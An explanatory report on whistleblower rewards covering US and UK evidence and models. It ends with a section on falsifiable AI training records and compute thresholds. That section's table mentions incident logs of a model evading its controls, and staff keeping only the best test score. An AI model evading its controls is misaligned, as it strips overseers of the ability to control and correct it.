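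Fear mattered in the schools as well. Three-quarters of the employees thought they might face problems if they reported an absence, and those who thought so were about 8 percentage points less likely to report. The promise of confidentiality did not reassure them much, perhaps because a teacher whose absence only two colleagues could have noticed would know whom to suspect.

Survey experiments give some support to the same concern. Feldman and Lobel (2010), in *The incentives matrix*, asked a representative panel of more than 2,000 employees how they would respond to rewards, legal duties to report, liability for silence and protection from retaliation. They found that in some cases offering money would lead to less reporting. The questions were hypothetical, though, and people may be more willing to turn down an imaginary reward than a real one.

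A whistleblower reward can benefit other people instead of the whistleblower. Kelly, Lennard and Tian found that these prosocial rewards made people more likely to report than no reward did, and motivated them no less than cash. They found weak evidence that the rewards worked by making whistleblowing seem more moral. Such rewards might suit insiders who don't want to be paid for reporting, but they wouldn't help someone who needs money to replace a salary.

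Very large rewards can fail because they leave fewer employees who know enough to report. McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes a theoretical model in which companies respond to high rewards by sharing less information with employees. It gives the example of Theranos, a blood-testing company whose founder tightly controlled what staff could learn about its faulty devices. The inequality assumes an insider who already knows that a record is false, but a company that expects a bounty has a motive to limit how many employees know.

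The crowding-out problem matters most in practice when people think about a reward they cannot get. *Hijacking the Moral Imperative*, by Berger, Perreault and Wainberg, found that incentives can displace the wish to do the right thing in certain contexts. According to ASIS International's *Whistleblowing Money v. Motivation* (2018), the researchers gave 166 graduate accounting students descriptions of frauds and asked how likely somebody was to report them. The students thought a report more likely when the whistleblower would receive a reward. The results were also consistent with the researchers' prediction that people who are thinking about money may be less likely to report when no reward is available. An employee could be in this position if she learns about the SEC program's large rewards and then finds that the fraud she discovered is too small to qualify.

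## Do rewards cause more fraud to be found or prevented?

Qui tam suits have produced 71% of recoveries under the False Claims Act since 1986, but the government would have recovered some of that money without them. Suppose, as an invented example, that investigators and unpaid informants would expose 40 frauds a year without rewards. Once the government offers a reward, paid whistleblowers report 45 frauds, 25 of which would have been exposed anyway, and investigators find another 15. Paid whistleblowers account for 45 of the 60 frauds exposed, or 75%, but the reward has added only 20 to the total.

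The share can also understate the effect of rewards. If companies cheat less because they fear their own staff will report them, whistleblowers have less fraud to expose and the government recovers less.

To measure the effect of a reward, researchers must estimate what would have happened without it, or with a smaller one. Governments don't introduce rewards at random, so most studies compare industries, regions or periods in which whistleblowers had more or less reason to come forward. The results may be misleading if those industries, regions or periods also differed in other ways.

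### Who exposes large frauds

Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) traced who exposed 216 frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed the most, 17%, according to the summary in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021). The media and regulators outside the financial markets exposed 13% each, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%.

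Dyck, Morse and Zingales then compared industries and found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. In health care, the government pays many of the bills and an employee can often bring a qui tam suit. Employees in every industry come across fraud at work, so the gap suggests that the prospect of money made health care workers more willing to report it.

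The gap could have other causes, though. Health care workers may feel a stronger professional duty to speak up, and more of them handle the bills in which the fraud appears. The comparison also rests on few cases, since health care was only one industry among many. And because the sample contains only frauds that somebody exposed, it cannot show whether fewer frauds went undetected at health care companies.

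Once a case is open, insiders seem to make it stronger. Call, Martin and colleagues (2018), in *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, compared federal cases over false financial statements that did and did not involve an employee whistleblower. The data covered 1,133 firms that faced such cases between 1978 and 2012, 145 of them with at least one whistleblower complaint, according to the law firm Scarinci Hollenbeck. After allowing for differences such as the number and type of violations, they found that cases with a whistleblower ended in higher penalties and longer prison sentences. In an earlier version of the research, penalties were 30% higher and prison sentences nearly twice as long, according to Compliance Week's news report *Study*.

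The findings on speed are more mixed. According to JD Supra, the earlier version reported that whistleblowers lengthened investigation and enforcement by an average of ten months, perhaps because investigators had more information to check. The published version reports that regulators began proceedings sooner when a whistleblower was involved. Both could be true, since a case can start sooner and still take longer to finish.

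These results are associations. A large, flagrant fraud is more likely to alarm an employee, and it would attract heavy penalties anyway. The study could adjust only for measured differences, which do not include everything that makes one fraud worse than another. More importantly, it examined whistleblowers rather than rewards. The SEC program did not exist for most of the period, and the increase in penalties appeared before it began. Insiders evidently gave regulators useful evidence without an SEC bounty, so the study cannot show how many more would have done so for money.

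### Larger rewards and more suits

Dey and her colleagues tested the effect of money more directly. The False Claims Act applies nationally, but each federal appeals court interprets it for the trial courts in its own region, or circuit. Dey and her colleagues identified three decisions that made suits more valuable to relators in one circuit but not in the others.

In 1994 the Ninth Circuit held that the government could not veto a settlement in a case it had declined to join. This let whistleblowers offer companies a broader release from liability in exchange for more money. In 2002 the Eighth Circuit held that damages could exceed the amount in the whistleblower's original complaint. A 2007 decision in an Illinois case allowed penalties far larger than the government's actual loss.

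Using data on 5,138 qui tam suits from 1994 to 2012, the researchers measured how much the number of suits changed in the affected courts after each decision, then subtracted the change in other courts over the same years. For example, if suits rose by 10% in the affected courts and 3% elsewhere, they would attribute an increase of roughly 7% to the decision. This method removes the effects of national trends and of lasting differences between states such as California and Ohio.

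The affected courts received 6.9% more suits. An average court received 2.88 a year, so the increase was about one extra suit per court every five years. Other courts did not lose suits, which suggests that the increase did not come from relators moving their cases to friendlier courts. Employees were also no less likely to report the problem inside the company before suing, although companies often fear that rewards will discourage this.

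As the number of suits grew, the proportion ending in a settlement rose by about 3 percentage points, from an average of roughly 18.5%. It should have fallen if the extra suits were worthless. The proportion that the government joined rose by a similar amount. The government also spent 36.5% longer investigating the average suit, which the researchers take as a sign that the information was worth pursuing.

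The extra suits alone are unlikely to explain the whole rise in settlements. Out of 100 suits, 18 or 19 would normally settle. With 6.9 more suits and a settlement rate 3 percentage points higher, about 23 would settle. The extra suits could account for all of that increase only if around two-thirds of them settled, more than three times the usual rate. More likely, the decisions also changed how ordinary suits ended. The Ninth Circuit's decision made it easier for a relator to settle without the government, and Dey and colleagues note that it may have led officials to join more cases so that they could oversee the terms. Longer investigations and more frequent intervention might therefore reflect both the government's loss of its veto and better evidence from insiders.

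The researchers checked whether the government had simply become more active in the affected courts, and found smaller effects on the False Claims Act cases that the government started itself. But the veto applied only to relators' suits, so this check cannot rule out the problem.

The Illinois decision is a weaker test than the other two. The researchers treat it as an appeals-court ruling, but the opinion they cite comes from a trial court, whose rulings other judges in the circuit need not follow. Because only three circuits were affected, some local event could also have influenced the results. In addition, roughly 2,500 suits from the period were still sealed.

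Even so, this is the best field evidence that larger rewards lead more insiders to come forward. Raising an existing reward had a modest effect on the number of suits. Relators in the comparison courts could still expect at least 15% of a successful recovery, so the study cannot show how many people would have sued without a reward.

The same study gives a less bleak picture of relators' lives than the interviews by Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello. Among employees who had first complained internally, 37% said the company had fired them and 20% reported no retaliation. Relators' annual incomes were up to $6,500 lower than those of similar colleagues, even ten years later. The average expected reward was about $140,000, which would cover that loss for more than 20 years. But the researchers estimated income from each person's neighbourhood, a rough measure that could miss a sharp fall in pay.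 The $140,000 is also an average over all suits, and most relators received nothing.

### What Medicare stopped paying for

A suit may save the government more by stopping a fraud than by recovering what it has already lost. Leder-Luis (2023), in *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, tried to measure these savings for Medicare. He grouped lawsuits that made similar allegations and studied four groups, each with more than $100 million in total settlements.

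To estimate what Medicare would have spent without the suits, he looked for other types of spending that had grown in the same way before anyone sued. Because fraudulent billing often grows unusually fast, he also accepted matches whose growth came earlier or later. He combined the best matches into one comparison series and followed it for five years after the first suit. He estimated the savings as the gap between that series and actual spending. Where patients moved to a cheaper treatment, he subtracted its cost. For the last group in the table, he compared hospitals instead of types of spending.

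| Alleged conduct | Settlements | Estimated savings over five years | Savings per dollar of settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals manipulated extra payments for unusually costly patients | $923 million | $17.5 billion | $18.92 |
| Allergan promoted Botox for unapproved uses | $600 million | −$42 million | −$0.07 |
| Hospitals admitted spine patients who could have gone home the same day | $214 million | $281 million | $1.31 |
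| Hospitals admitted other patients unnecessarily | $172 million | $1.2 billion | $7.09 |
| Total | $1.9 billion | $18.9 billion | $9.90 |

The FDA approved Botox for migraine about two months after the settlement, so spending on the drug did not fall. Doctors could then properly prescribe it for a use that the company had allegedly promoted before approval.

Outlier payments account for 92% of the total savings. Medicare usually paid a hospital a fixed amount for each type of case, but it added an outlier payment when a patient's treatment was exceptionally expensive. It estimated the cost of treatment by multiplying the hospital's listed charges by an old ratio of costs to charges, so a hospital could get more money by raising its charges. In an example from the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Effectiveness of the Revised Medicare Outlier Payment Regulations* (2005), a hospital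 that raised its charge for a heart procedure from $150,000 to $300,000 could increase its outlier payment from $3,410 to $44,090, even if the procedure cost no more to perform.

A relator sued Tenet Healthcare, a large hospital company, over Medicare outlier payments on November 4, 2002, and the payments soon fell by more than half. Leder-Luis attributes the fall to this suit and others like it. But Tenet's outlier payments were already becoming a public scandal. An investment analyst had estimated that they made up about 23% of the company's Medicare income, compared with 6% at comparable hospitals, and federal auditors were preparing an investigation, according to California Healthline's *Problems at Tenet Prompt CMS To Probe Hospital Outlier Payments Nationwide*. By November 13, the head of the agency that runs Medicare had promised to change the payment formula.

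The suit was under seal, so other hospitals had little chance of knowing about it, but they could read about the investigation and the promised rule change in the newspapers. In January 2003 Tenet said it would reduce its outlier payments from $65 million to $8 million a month. California Healthline's *Tenet To Voluntarily Reduce Medicare Outlier Payments by $700 Million Per Year* reports that the company was anticipating the new rules.

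Medicare changed the formula later that year, mainly by using more recent cost figures. At 362 hospitals that had received large outlier payments, these payments fell from 9.1% of ordinary inpatient payments in December 2002 to 5.2% a year later. Medicare officials expected the new rules to save at least $9 billion over five years, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General. That is about half of the $17.5 billion that Leder-Luis credits to the suits, and the announcement of the change probably explains some of the rest. The suits recovered $923 million, but they probably did not cause most of the $17.5 billion.

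Without the outlier cases, the suits saved about $1.5 billion on settlements of just under $1 billion, a much lower return but still a good one. Leder-Luis estimates that the government spent less than $108.5 million on health care qui tam suits in 2018. He does not count savings after the fifth year or any effect on other kinds of fraud, both of which could be large.

His overall estimate also depends heavily on the assumptions. The total savings are $5.6 billion if spending would otherwise have stayed at its level before the suits, and $13.7 billion if it would have kept growing in a straight line. Another version of his main method gives $27.6 billion. All of these figures include the outlier payments, so they give the suits credit for the rule change.

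Leder-Luis chose large, successful cases, which are a poor guide to the average suit. He also states that he did not compare the False Claims Act with having no reward. His results are best read as estimates of the effects of particular suits after they were filed. They are evidence about rewards only if the relators would not have come forward without a reward, or if the government would not have caught the frauds itself.

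A relator's share depends on past losses, so reporting a small fraud that would have continued for decades earns a small reward, even if stopping it saves the government far more. Leder-Luis suggests that the government could base part of the reward on the savings that follow, but it would then have to estimate those savings, which his case studies show is hard.

### Hospital admissions and ambulance rides

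Newer research supports one of his results. *Reducing Waste through Anti-Fraud Enforcement* (Howard and Leder-Luis, 2026) examines suits that accused hospitals of admitting too many patients from the emergency department. It uses all the relevant Medicare claims from 2005 to 2019 and differences in when hospitals faced suits. The suits reduced admission rates by 3.6 percentage points without increasing deaths, and saved Medicare about $1.3 billion over five years, close to the earlier estimate of $1.2 billion for unnecessary admissions. The two studies use different methods, but they are not fully independent because they share an author and cover similar suits.

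Suits against ambulance companies seem to have achieved much less. Medicare pays for an ambulance to take kidney patients to dialysis only if they cannot travel safely any other way. It spent $7.7 billion on regular dialysis rides between 2003 and 2017, some of it on patients who could have taken a car. *Ambulance Taxis* (Eliason, League and colleagues, 2025) compared districts before and after three kinds of government response. It found that the first civil suit in a district had no statistically significant effect on payments over the next two years. Criminal cases reduced payments by 19%. A rule that made companies document a patient's medical need in advance reduced them by 68%, with no sign of harm to patients.

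The margin of error for the civil result runs from a fall of about 23% to a rise of about 19%, so a useful reduction is possible. The government may also have started some of the civil cases without a relator. But even a 23% fall would be far smaller than the effect of the rule. The researchers calculate that Medicare would have saved $4.8 billion if it had introduced the rule in 2003 instead of testing it from 2014.

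They offer two reasons why lawsuits did so little. Companies that cheated were unlikely to be caught, and many had too little money to pay a large judgment. A large reward does little to deter a company that can close before anyone collects. Suits may have changed hospitals' behaviour more because a hospital chain has assets to lose and expects to bill Medicare for decades.

The ambulance rule also worked without an insider. It relied on paperwork, but that paperwork had to include a physician's approval, so the company's word was no longer enough to establish a patient's need. If a regulator can get evidence from someone outside the company before paying a claim, it may gain more from doing so than from rewarding people who expose false claims afterwards.

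### Accounting fraud after Dodd-Frank

Researchers can observe the Medicare spending that a suit is supposed to reduce, but accounting fraud is harder to study because nobody knows how much goes undetected. Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work?* points out that the SEC's totals for tips, sanctions and awards don't prove that its program deters fraud.

Detected fraud can rise even when actual fraud falls. Suppose companies commit 100 accounting frauds a year and regulators detect 30. After a reward is introduced, companies commit only 80, but insiders help regulators detect 40.

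Philip Berger and Heemin Lee (2022) compared companies that the Dodd-Frank Act affected to different degrees. Many states have their own false claims laws that reward whistleblowers. If a state's pension fund owns shares in a company, false accounts can cost the state money, so the company's employees might already have had a reason to report accounting fraud before the SEC program existed. The SEC's rewards were a bigger change for employees of other companies. Berger and Lee found that fraud fell more at those other companies after Dodd-Frank, as it should have if rewards deter fraud.

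Lee's related work found that exposure to state false claims laws reduced a company's probability of accounting fraud by 7%, and that the SEC program reduced it by a similar amount, according to Chicago Booth. With a 7% reduction, 93 of every 100 companies that would otherwise have falsified their accounts would still do so.

Companies that attract state pension funds may differ from those that don't, for instance in size or how closely investors watch them. The comparison works only if fraud would have changed in the same way at both groups without the program, and the aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis could easily have affected them differently. Researchers also have to infer fraud from enforcement cases or warning signs in the accounts, so companies that learn to falsify their accounts more carefully may appear to have reformed. Dodd-Frank also strengthened protection from retaliation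 when it introduced the rewards. A lower rate of fraud after 2010 could be due to either change, so the 7% is better evidence for the effect of the whole program than for the effect of the rewards alone.

### Whether any of this applies to a falsified test result

In *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers*, a survey of research on reward programs, Spagnolo and Nyreröd describe the evidence as "rather encouraging". That is fair on whether rewards bring out information, but somewhat generous on whether they prevent fraud. The evidence also comes almost entirely from payments and company accounts. None of these studies isolates the effect of rewards on falsified technical records, such as invented stability tests or altered steel certificates.

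Some of the suits in these studies did involve such records. About 16% of the suits in the study by Dey and colleagues concerned the Defense Department, which buys a lot of equipment that has to pass tests. The study's 6.9% figure is an average across these suits and those about hospital bills and all other kinds of fraud. In the ambulance cases, prosecutors accused some companies of manipulating documents to justify rides, but Eliason and colleagues measured rides and payments rather than how many of the documents were false.

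Leder-Luis had to leave out some cases because the falsification was not visible in Medicare's claims data. His method needs a measurement that changes when the fraud stops. When hospitals stop admitting patients unnecessarily, for example, Medicare pays for fewer admissions. But a foundry that stops inventing test results may send the Navy the same number of certificates at the same price, with similar figures on them.

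Measuring how rewards affect technical records would require the same kind of evidence that an inspector needs to catch a careful forger. For example, the Navy could keep samples of steel from many foundries, offer a reward for exposing false certificates at some of them, and retest samples from before and after the offer. If mismatches between certificates and retests fell more at the foundries with the reward than at the others, that would show that the reward had deterred falsification. But the retests might catch so many forgeries that the Navy no longer needed the reward.

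## What does paying for tips cost, and when does it go wrong?

A reward costs taxpayers little directly, because the money comes from the wrongdoer and a useless tip earns nothing. But someone still has to read the useless tips, and the prospect of money can tempt people to lie or to let a fraud grow before they report it.

### Finding 150 true tips among 15,000

Suppose an agency receives 15,000 tips a year, about as many as the SEC received in fiscal 2025 excluding those from its two mass filers. Suppose also that 1% of the tips are true, and that reviewers pass 90% of the true tips and 5% of the rest to investigators. These three percentages are invented. Investigators then receive 135 of the 150 true tips, along with about 743 of the 14,850 that are mistaken, irrelevant or dishonest. Only about 15% of their leads are true, even though the reviewers judge most tips correctly.

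Catching every true tip would raise that share only to 17%. Letting through 1% of bad tips instead of 5% would raise it to 48%. Reviewers therefore need to be very good at dismissing bad tips, which takes time.

Now suppose a larger reward doubles the number of tips and the agency hires no additional staff. If reviewers hurry, they might pass only 80% of the true tips, along with 10% of the false ones. Investigators still have time for only 878 leads, which they choose at random.

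| | True tips received | Leads passed on | True leads passed on | True leads investigated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 tips, careful review | 150 | 878 | 135 | 135 |
| 30,000 tips, 1% true, careful review | 300 | 1,755 | 270 | 135 |
| 30,000 tips, 1% true, hurried review | 300 | 3,210 | 240 | 66 |
| 30,000 tips, no extra true ones, hurried review | 150 | 3,105 | 120 | 34 |

In the third row, twice as many people send true tips because of the reward, yet the agency investigates half as many true cases as before. Real investigators would choose cases better than at random, so the drop would be smaller. Still, an agency that offers a larger reward without hiring more staff may catch less fraud. In fiscal 2023, the SEC's screening office handled about six items per person per working day.

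### Lawyers who sort the tips

Alexander Platt, a law professor at the University of Kansas, argues that private lawyers now do much of this sorting. In *The Whistleblower Industrial Complex* (Platt, 2023), he calculates that the SEC received 49 whistleblower tips per working day in 2021. He concludes that the SEC had "effectively privatized" the choice of which tips to pursue, as had the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which polices derivatives markets and runs a similar program.

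Platt used freedom of information requests to get data on every successful whistleblower in the SEC and CFTC programs through 2020. In his 2022 summary of the research, he reported that both agencies had made twice as many awards to people with lawyers as to people without. Clients of one law firm received a fifth of the SEC's award money, and clients of one firm, possibly the same one, received two-thirds of the CFTC's. About a quarter of the SEC's money went to clients of lawyers who had once worked there.

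An agency has reason to read lawyers' tips first, because lawyers who are paid only if the client wins should turn away weak cases. If they submitted 3,000 tips of which 5% were true, the careful review in the example would produce 278 leads, instead of 878, with the same 135 true ones among them.

Platt objects partly to the cost. He puts lawyers' usual fee at 30% to 40% of the award, plus costs, and estimates that lawyers and other intermediaries took as much as $300 million through 2020. He says the SEC could have used that money to roughly quadruple its tip-sifting staff. Fees also weaken the incentive to report. The laboratory manager in the earlier example valued her possible award at $300,000 today, against an expected career loss of $450,000. A 40% fee would cut the award's value to $180,000.

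Platt also worries about accountability. Some former SEC officials who now represent whistleblowers have said publicly that they use their relationships with the agency's investigators to learn about confidential investigations. Platt says these lawyers also tell clients to gather evidence in ways that would be illegal for the agency itself.

In *WNN Exclusive*, Schweller and Schepis (2022) responded in defence of the program. They wrote for Whistleblower Network News and relied heavily on Stephen Kohn, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers. Using the same SEC documents, they counted 64 law firms with successful clients and said that more than 80% of those firms had never employed a former SEC lawyer. They also found 54 successful whistleblowers who had no lawyer, and no direct evidence of favouritism.

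These figures don't refute Platt's, because he counted money as well as firms, and a few firms can receive much of the money even if many win something. The 54 successes are hard to interpret without knowing how many people applied without a lawyer. But Platt's figures don't prove favouritism, because experienced lawyers can choose the strongest clients. His evidence is better on cost and concentration than on whether the SEC treats equally good tips differently.

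### False reports and the size of the reward

A mistaken tip wastes time, and a convincing lie can also harm an innocent company. In *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers* (2014), a note to Parliament, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) warned that rewards might attract opportunists with rumours or public information. They also feared that someone might lure others into an insider-dealing conspiracy to report them.

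The National Whistleblower Center, a US advocacy group, replies that false reports are rare because a reward depends on officials checking the information and winning a case with it. This is a good answer to worries about paying for lies, but checking false reports still costs money. Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo (2017), in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, also note that fraudulent reports have not been a major problem in several US programs. Their theoretical model suggests that larger rewards need tougher penalties for lying, and that rewards won't work where courts make too many mistakes.

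In *A theory of whistleblower rewards* (2016), Yehonatan Givati, a law professor at the Hebrew University, studied how large a reward should be. In his model, an employer decides whether to break the law, and an employee decides whether to report. An employee who reports loses something, such as future job prospects, and a false report has some chance of succeeding.

In a simplified model, the employer gains G by breaking the law and pays a sanction S if a report succeeds. A true report succeeds with probability a, and a false one with a lower probability b. The employee cares only about money, and her personal cost of reporting is equally likely to be anything from zero to C. If the reward is R, she reports a real violation whenever aR exceeds her cost, which happens with probability aR/C. She falsely reports an innocent employer with probability bR/C.

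A guilty employer therefore expects to pay a²RS/C, and an innocent one expects to pay b²RS/C. Breaking the law stops being profitable when the difference between them reaches G. The smallest reward that deters the employer is

R = (G/S) × C/(a² − b²)

Suppose the employer would gain $2 million, the sanction is $10 million, and the employee's cost could be as high as $3 million. Suppose also that a true report succeeds 80% of the time and a false one 20%. The reward must then be $1 million. Doubling either the employer's gain or the employee's maximum cost would double the required reward.

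If false reports succeed 60% of the time, the necessary reward rises to about $2.1 million. The more likely innocent employers are to be punished, the less reason employers have to obey the law, so guilty employers must face a still higher risk. The larger reward also brings out more liars, and an innocent employer's chance of punishment rises from about 1% to 26%. Givati concludes that it is better to offer no reward and tolerate the violation once false reports become convincing enough, or if whistleblowers stand to lose a great deal personally.

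A reward also has to be smaller than the sanction. If the government paid $12 million for reporting a violation with a $10 million sanction, an employer could deliberately break the law, have an employee report it and split the $2 million profit with her. The SEC program prevents this by capping rewards at 30% of the sanction. But a company facing a $10 million sanction can still afford to offer an employee more than her $3 million reward to stay silent. This is risky for the company, since she could take the money and report anyway.

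Givati finds that rewards are better than hiring investigators when few false reports succeed. He reasons that a reward only moves money from one person to another, while an investigation uses up people's time. Rewards compare less favourably once lawyers' fees and the agency's screening costs are included.

Givati (2017), in *Of Snitches and Riches*, concludes from a related model that minor violations may need larger rewards than serious ones. The law punishes minor violations lightly, so deterring them requires a greater risk of discovery. A reward based on a percentage of the sanction does the opposite, paying less for minor violations. He also suggests paying more to a young employee at a start-up than to a car worker about to retire, because the younger person has more future earnings to lose. The SEC and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, set awards using rules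 that include none of the three factors he considers central: the offender's gain, the whistleblower's cost and the chance that a report succeeds.

### Waiting, and telling the boss

Because rewards usually grow with the amount recovered, an insider may be tempted to wait. Suppose she could get $3 million now or, because the fraud is growing, $3.9 million if she reports a year later. If a year's delay makes money worth 10% less to her and she sees a 25% chance that a colleague will report first and leave her with nothing, waiting is worth about $2.6 million, so she does better by reporting now. If the chance of a rival is only 5%, waiting is worth $3.3 million, but the SEC could make it worth less than reporting now by cutting her share from 30% to 25% for the delay. Waiting is safer when few colleagues know enough to report first, but that is also when an insider's information is more valuable.

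The SEC notes in its fiscal 2025 report that when whistleblowers delay, evidence can become harder to obtain and the agency can run out of time to bring a claim. It reduced eight awards for delay that year, but those whistleblowers may have been afraid or collecting proof rather than waiting for more money.

Rewards might also lead employees to bypass their managers. If a technician tells the head of the laboratory about an invented test result, the company may be able to correct it that afternoon, whereas an agency could take months to act. The British regulators feared that payments would undermine the internal reporting systems they were asking companies to build.

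Iwasaki (2025) modelled this problem and found that as outside rewards rise from zero, internal reporting first becomes more common, then declines and eventually stops. Managers presumably have more reason to listen when an employee could take her complaint elsewhere, but if the reward is large enough, she gives up a lot of money by letting the company fix the problem. In *How External Whistleblower Rewards Affect Internal Reporting*, Iwasaki adds that an outside case requires stronger proof, which takes longer to collect.

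The field evidence is more reassuring than the model. Dey and colleagues found no fall in internal reporting when False Claims Act suits became more valuable. The SEC can also pay more to people who use internal channels, and in fiscal 2025 it reduced no awards for a whistleblower's interference with those channels. Companies might protect themselves in a less useful way, by avoiding applicants who seem likely to report them. *Whistle‐blowing and the incentive to hire* (De Mot, 2024) considers this possibility, but direct evidence is scarce because managers have reason to hide the practice.

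### Paying people who took part

Someone who helped commit a fraud may know more about it than anyone else. A program that refuses to pay anyone who took part gives up much of the best information and lets conspirators trust one another more. But if the reward is too generous, a person can profit first from the fraud and then from reporting it.

RUSI's *Money Talks*, a commentary from a British defence and security research institute, explains that North American programs put the value of the information ahead of the whistleblower's motives and do not require the whistleblower to be innocent of the wrongdoing. The SEC reduces awards to people who took part instead of always refusing them. A reduction seems better than a ban for a junior employee who entered false figures on a manager's orders. It is harder to defend for the manager, and the False Claims Act treats him more severely if he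 planned the fraud.

### A reward that may not arrive

Awards are slow partly because they are paid only when there is money to share, so the agency has to investigate, win and collect before it knows how much to pay. Unpredictable awards are easier to avoid. If equally deserving whistleblowers receive a 30% share only one time in three, that share is worth, on average, no more than a guaranteed 10%, and a cautious person would prefer the guarantee.

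*SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments* (Sadoudi, 2026) reports that advocates warn the SEC's growing number of denials will discourage people from coming forward. Tips from people other than the two mass filers rose in 2025, which is some evidence against the warning. But potential whistleblowers may take years to notice that awards have become less likely, and the number of tips doesn't show whether the best-informed insiders stayed away.

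### Britain changes its mind

The British regulators rejected rewards in 2014, drawing on visits to US agencies in autumn 2013 and an FCA employee's secondment to the SEC. They objected that rewards helped only the few people whose information led to a fine, required costly administration and generated large legal fees. In Britain, fewer than 1% of whistleblowing cases led to financial penalties. FCA whistleblowing cases had also risen by 55% in 2012 and 42% in 2013 without rewards.

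Their strongest claim was that there was "no empirical evidence" that US rewards had increased the number or quality of tips in financial services. But Congress had created the SEC program only about three years before they visited, and very few cases had reached an award. The lack of evidence was a reason to be unsure, but it did not justify their conclusion that rewards would be unlikely to work.

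The National Whistleblower Center (2018) wrote to the Bank of England, which includes the PRA, demanding that it correct what the Center called misleading information in the note. The PRA's chief executive, Woods (2018), replied within two weeks. That year Sir David Green, a former head of the Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which prosecutes complex fraud in Britain, said that paying whistleblowers "just isn't British", according to Mondaq's *Rewarding whistleblowers will only be effective as part of a wider package*.

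A later SFO director, Nick Ephgrave, disagreed. In November 2024 he proposed paying 10% to 30% of the penalty when information led to a conviction, according to Cadwalader's *New whistleblower reward schemes would dramatically increase enforcement risk*. Criminal participants would get no money but could avoid prison. The Financial Conduct Authority also said it was discussing rewards with the government.

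The following month RUSI published Eliza Lockhart's *The Inside Track* (2024), which reviewed evidence from the United States and Canada. Lockhart found that rewards brought law enforcement more usable information, deterred economic crime and strengthened companies' own compliance. In her briefing note, she argued that rewards should be part of a wider system that compensates and protects all whistleblowers. This partly answers the regulators' complaint that rewards help only a few. Ashurst reports that Ephgrave called the case for reform "unanswerable".

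RUSI's *Rewarding whistleblowers can’t be done without wider reform* contrasts the 5% of SFO investigations that come from whistleblowers with the 86% of one US agency's penalties that did in 2022. This comparison deserves more caution than it usually gets, because the first figure counts investigations and the second counts money, so a single huge case could account for much of the difference. Paid tips contributed to about one in six of the SEC's larger cases, by the rough estimate given earlier.

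The tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), moved first, introducing a scheme in November 2025 modelled on that of the IRS. Its old discretionary scheme paid informants only about £1 million in total in 2023/24, according to Clifford Chance's *A sign of things to come* (2025). Under the new one, a person whose information leads HMRC to collect at least £1.5 million in tax could receive 15% to 30% of it, or £225,000 to £450,000 at the threshold, according to HMRC's *Reporting serious tax avoidance or evasion*. HMRC figures given to Pinsent Masons show that more than 1,200 investigations in one year collected enough to qualify for the new scheme, although most presumably did not depend on an informant.

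HMRC's rules address several of the 2014 objections. They deny rewards to anyone who planned and started the tax evasion or avoidance, and to anyone who reports anonymously. Informants must not investigate further or encourage a crime to get more information. But HMRC keeps complete discretion over payment, can refuse if it might have found the information through routine work, and gives informants no feedback while they wait, possibly for years. HMRC copied the IRS's award percentages, but not the mandatory awards and right to appeal that Congress gave IRS whistleblowers in 2006.

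The government's consultation on SFO rewards for whistleblowers opened on October 12, 2026, and closes on January 8, 2027, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Whistleblowing* (2026). Ward-Brennan (2026) reports in *'Moral hazard'* that the government is asking about eligibility, limits on rewards, and whether to make false reports and harassment of whistleblowers criminal offences. Hodge (2026) reports in *Corporate crime lawyers support UK proposals to pay whistleblowers* that white-collar crime lawyers called the plan a significant and "inevitable" step.

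Other lawyers told Ward-Brennan that a whistleblower's financial motives would always be open to question, including in front of a jury. The same concern had appeared in the 2014 note. It is most serious when a prosecution depends on the whistleblower's word. If a paid witness leads investigators to the original test cards, the jury can examine the cards and doesn't have to rely only on her honesty.

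## Which AI training and compute records could be false, and what protects a person who says so?

An AI company's counterparts to a foundry's test cards are the logs, spreadsheets and reports that build up while staff make a model. Staff train a model by running a huge collection of text and other data through it and repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. The largest models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, and training one occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Few people outside the company can see the training or the records of it.

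### What a training run leaves on file

| Record | What it contains | How someone could falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware log | The type and number of chips, and the hours they ran | Delete part of a run, or assign it to another project |
| Compute estimate | The total number of operations used in training | Enter a shorter running time or a lower chip speed |
| Data inventory | The sources and amount of data, and how staff filtered it | Leave out a source the company had no right to use |
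| Test results | The dangers staff tested for, the version of the model they tested, and the scores | Drop the bad attempts, or report tests that nobody ran |
| Incident log | Security breaches, and cases of a model evading its controls | Change the date of discovery to meet a reporting deadline |

Test results are easier to tamper with than the hardware log, because software writes most of the log and a cloud company that rents out the chips will have its own billing records. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so an employee who wants a reassuring score can run a test five times and keep only the best result. The person who writes the summary for a regulator may never see the other four results.

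Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, such as multiplying two decimal numbers). More capable models have generally needed more of it, and a company can estimate it before training starts. Legislators therefore use compute thresholds, which impose legal duties on a developer whose model took more than a set amount of training compute.

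### How to count to 10^25

The simplest estimate multiplies four numbers: the number of chips, each chip's peak speed, the fraction of that speed it achieves (its utilisation) and the running time in seconds. Suppose a company uses 10,000 chips for 30 days. Each has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, about that of Nvidia's H100 in a number format common in training. The chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, so utilisation is 40%. Thirty days is 2,592,000 seconds, and the total is

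10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP

This is just above the European Union's threshold of 10^25. California and New York set theirs at 10^26, which the company would pass if it used 100,000 chips for the same 30 days.

A second estimate uses the size of the model and its training data instead of the hardware. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of a word, in the data. Two produce the model's prediction, and four calculate how to adjust the parameter. A model with 115 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × 115 billion × 15 trillion operations, which also comes to about 1.04 × 10^25.

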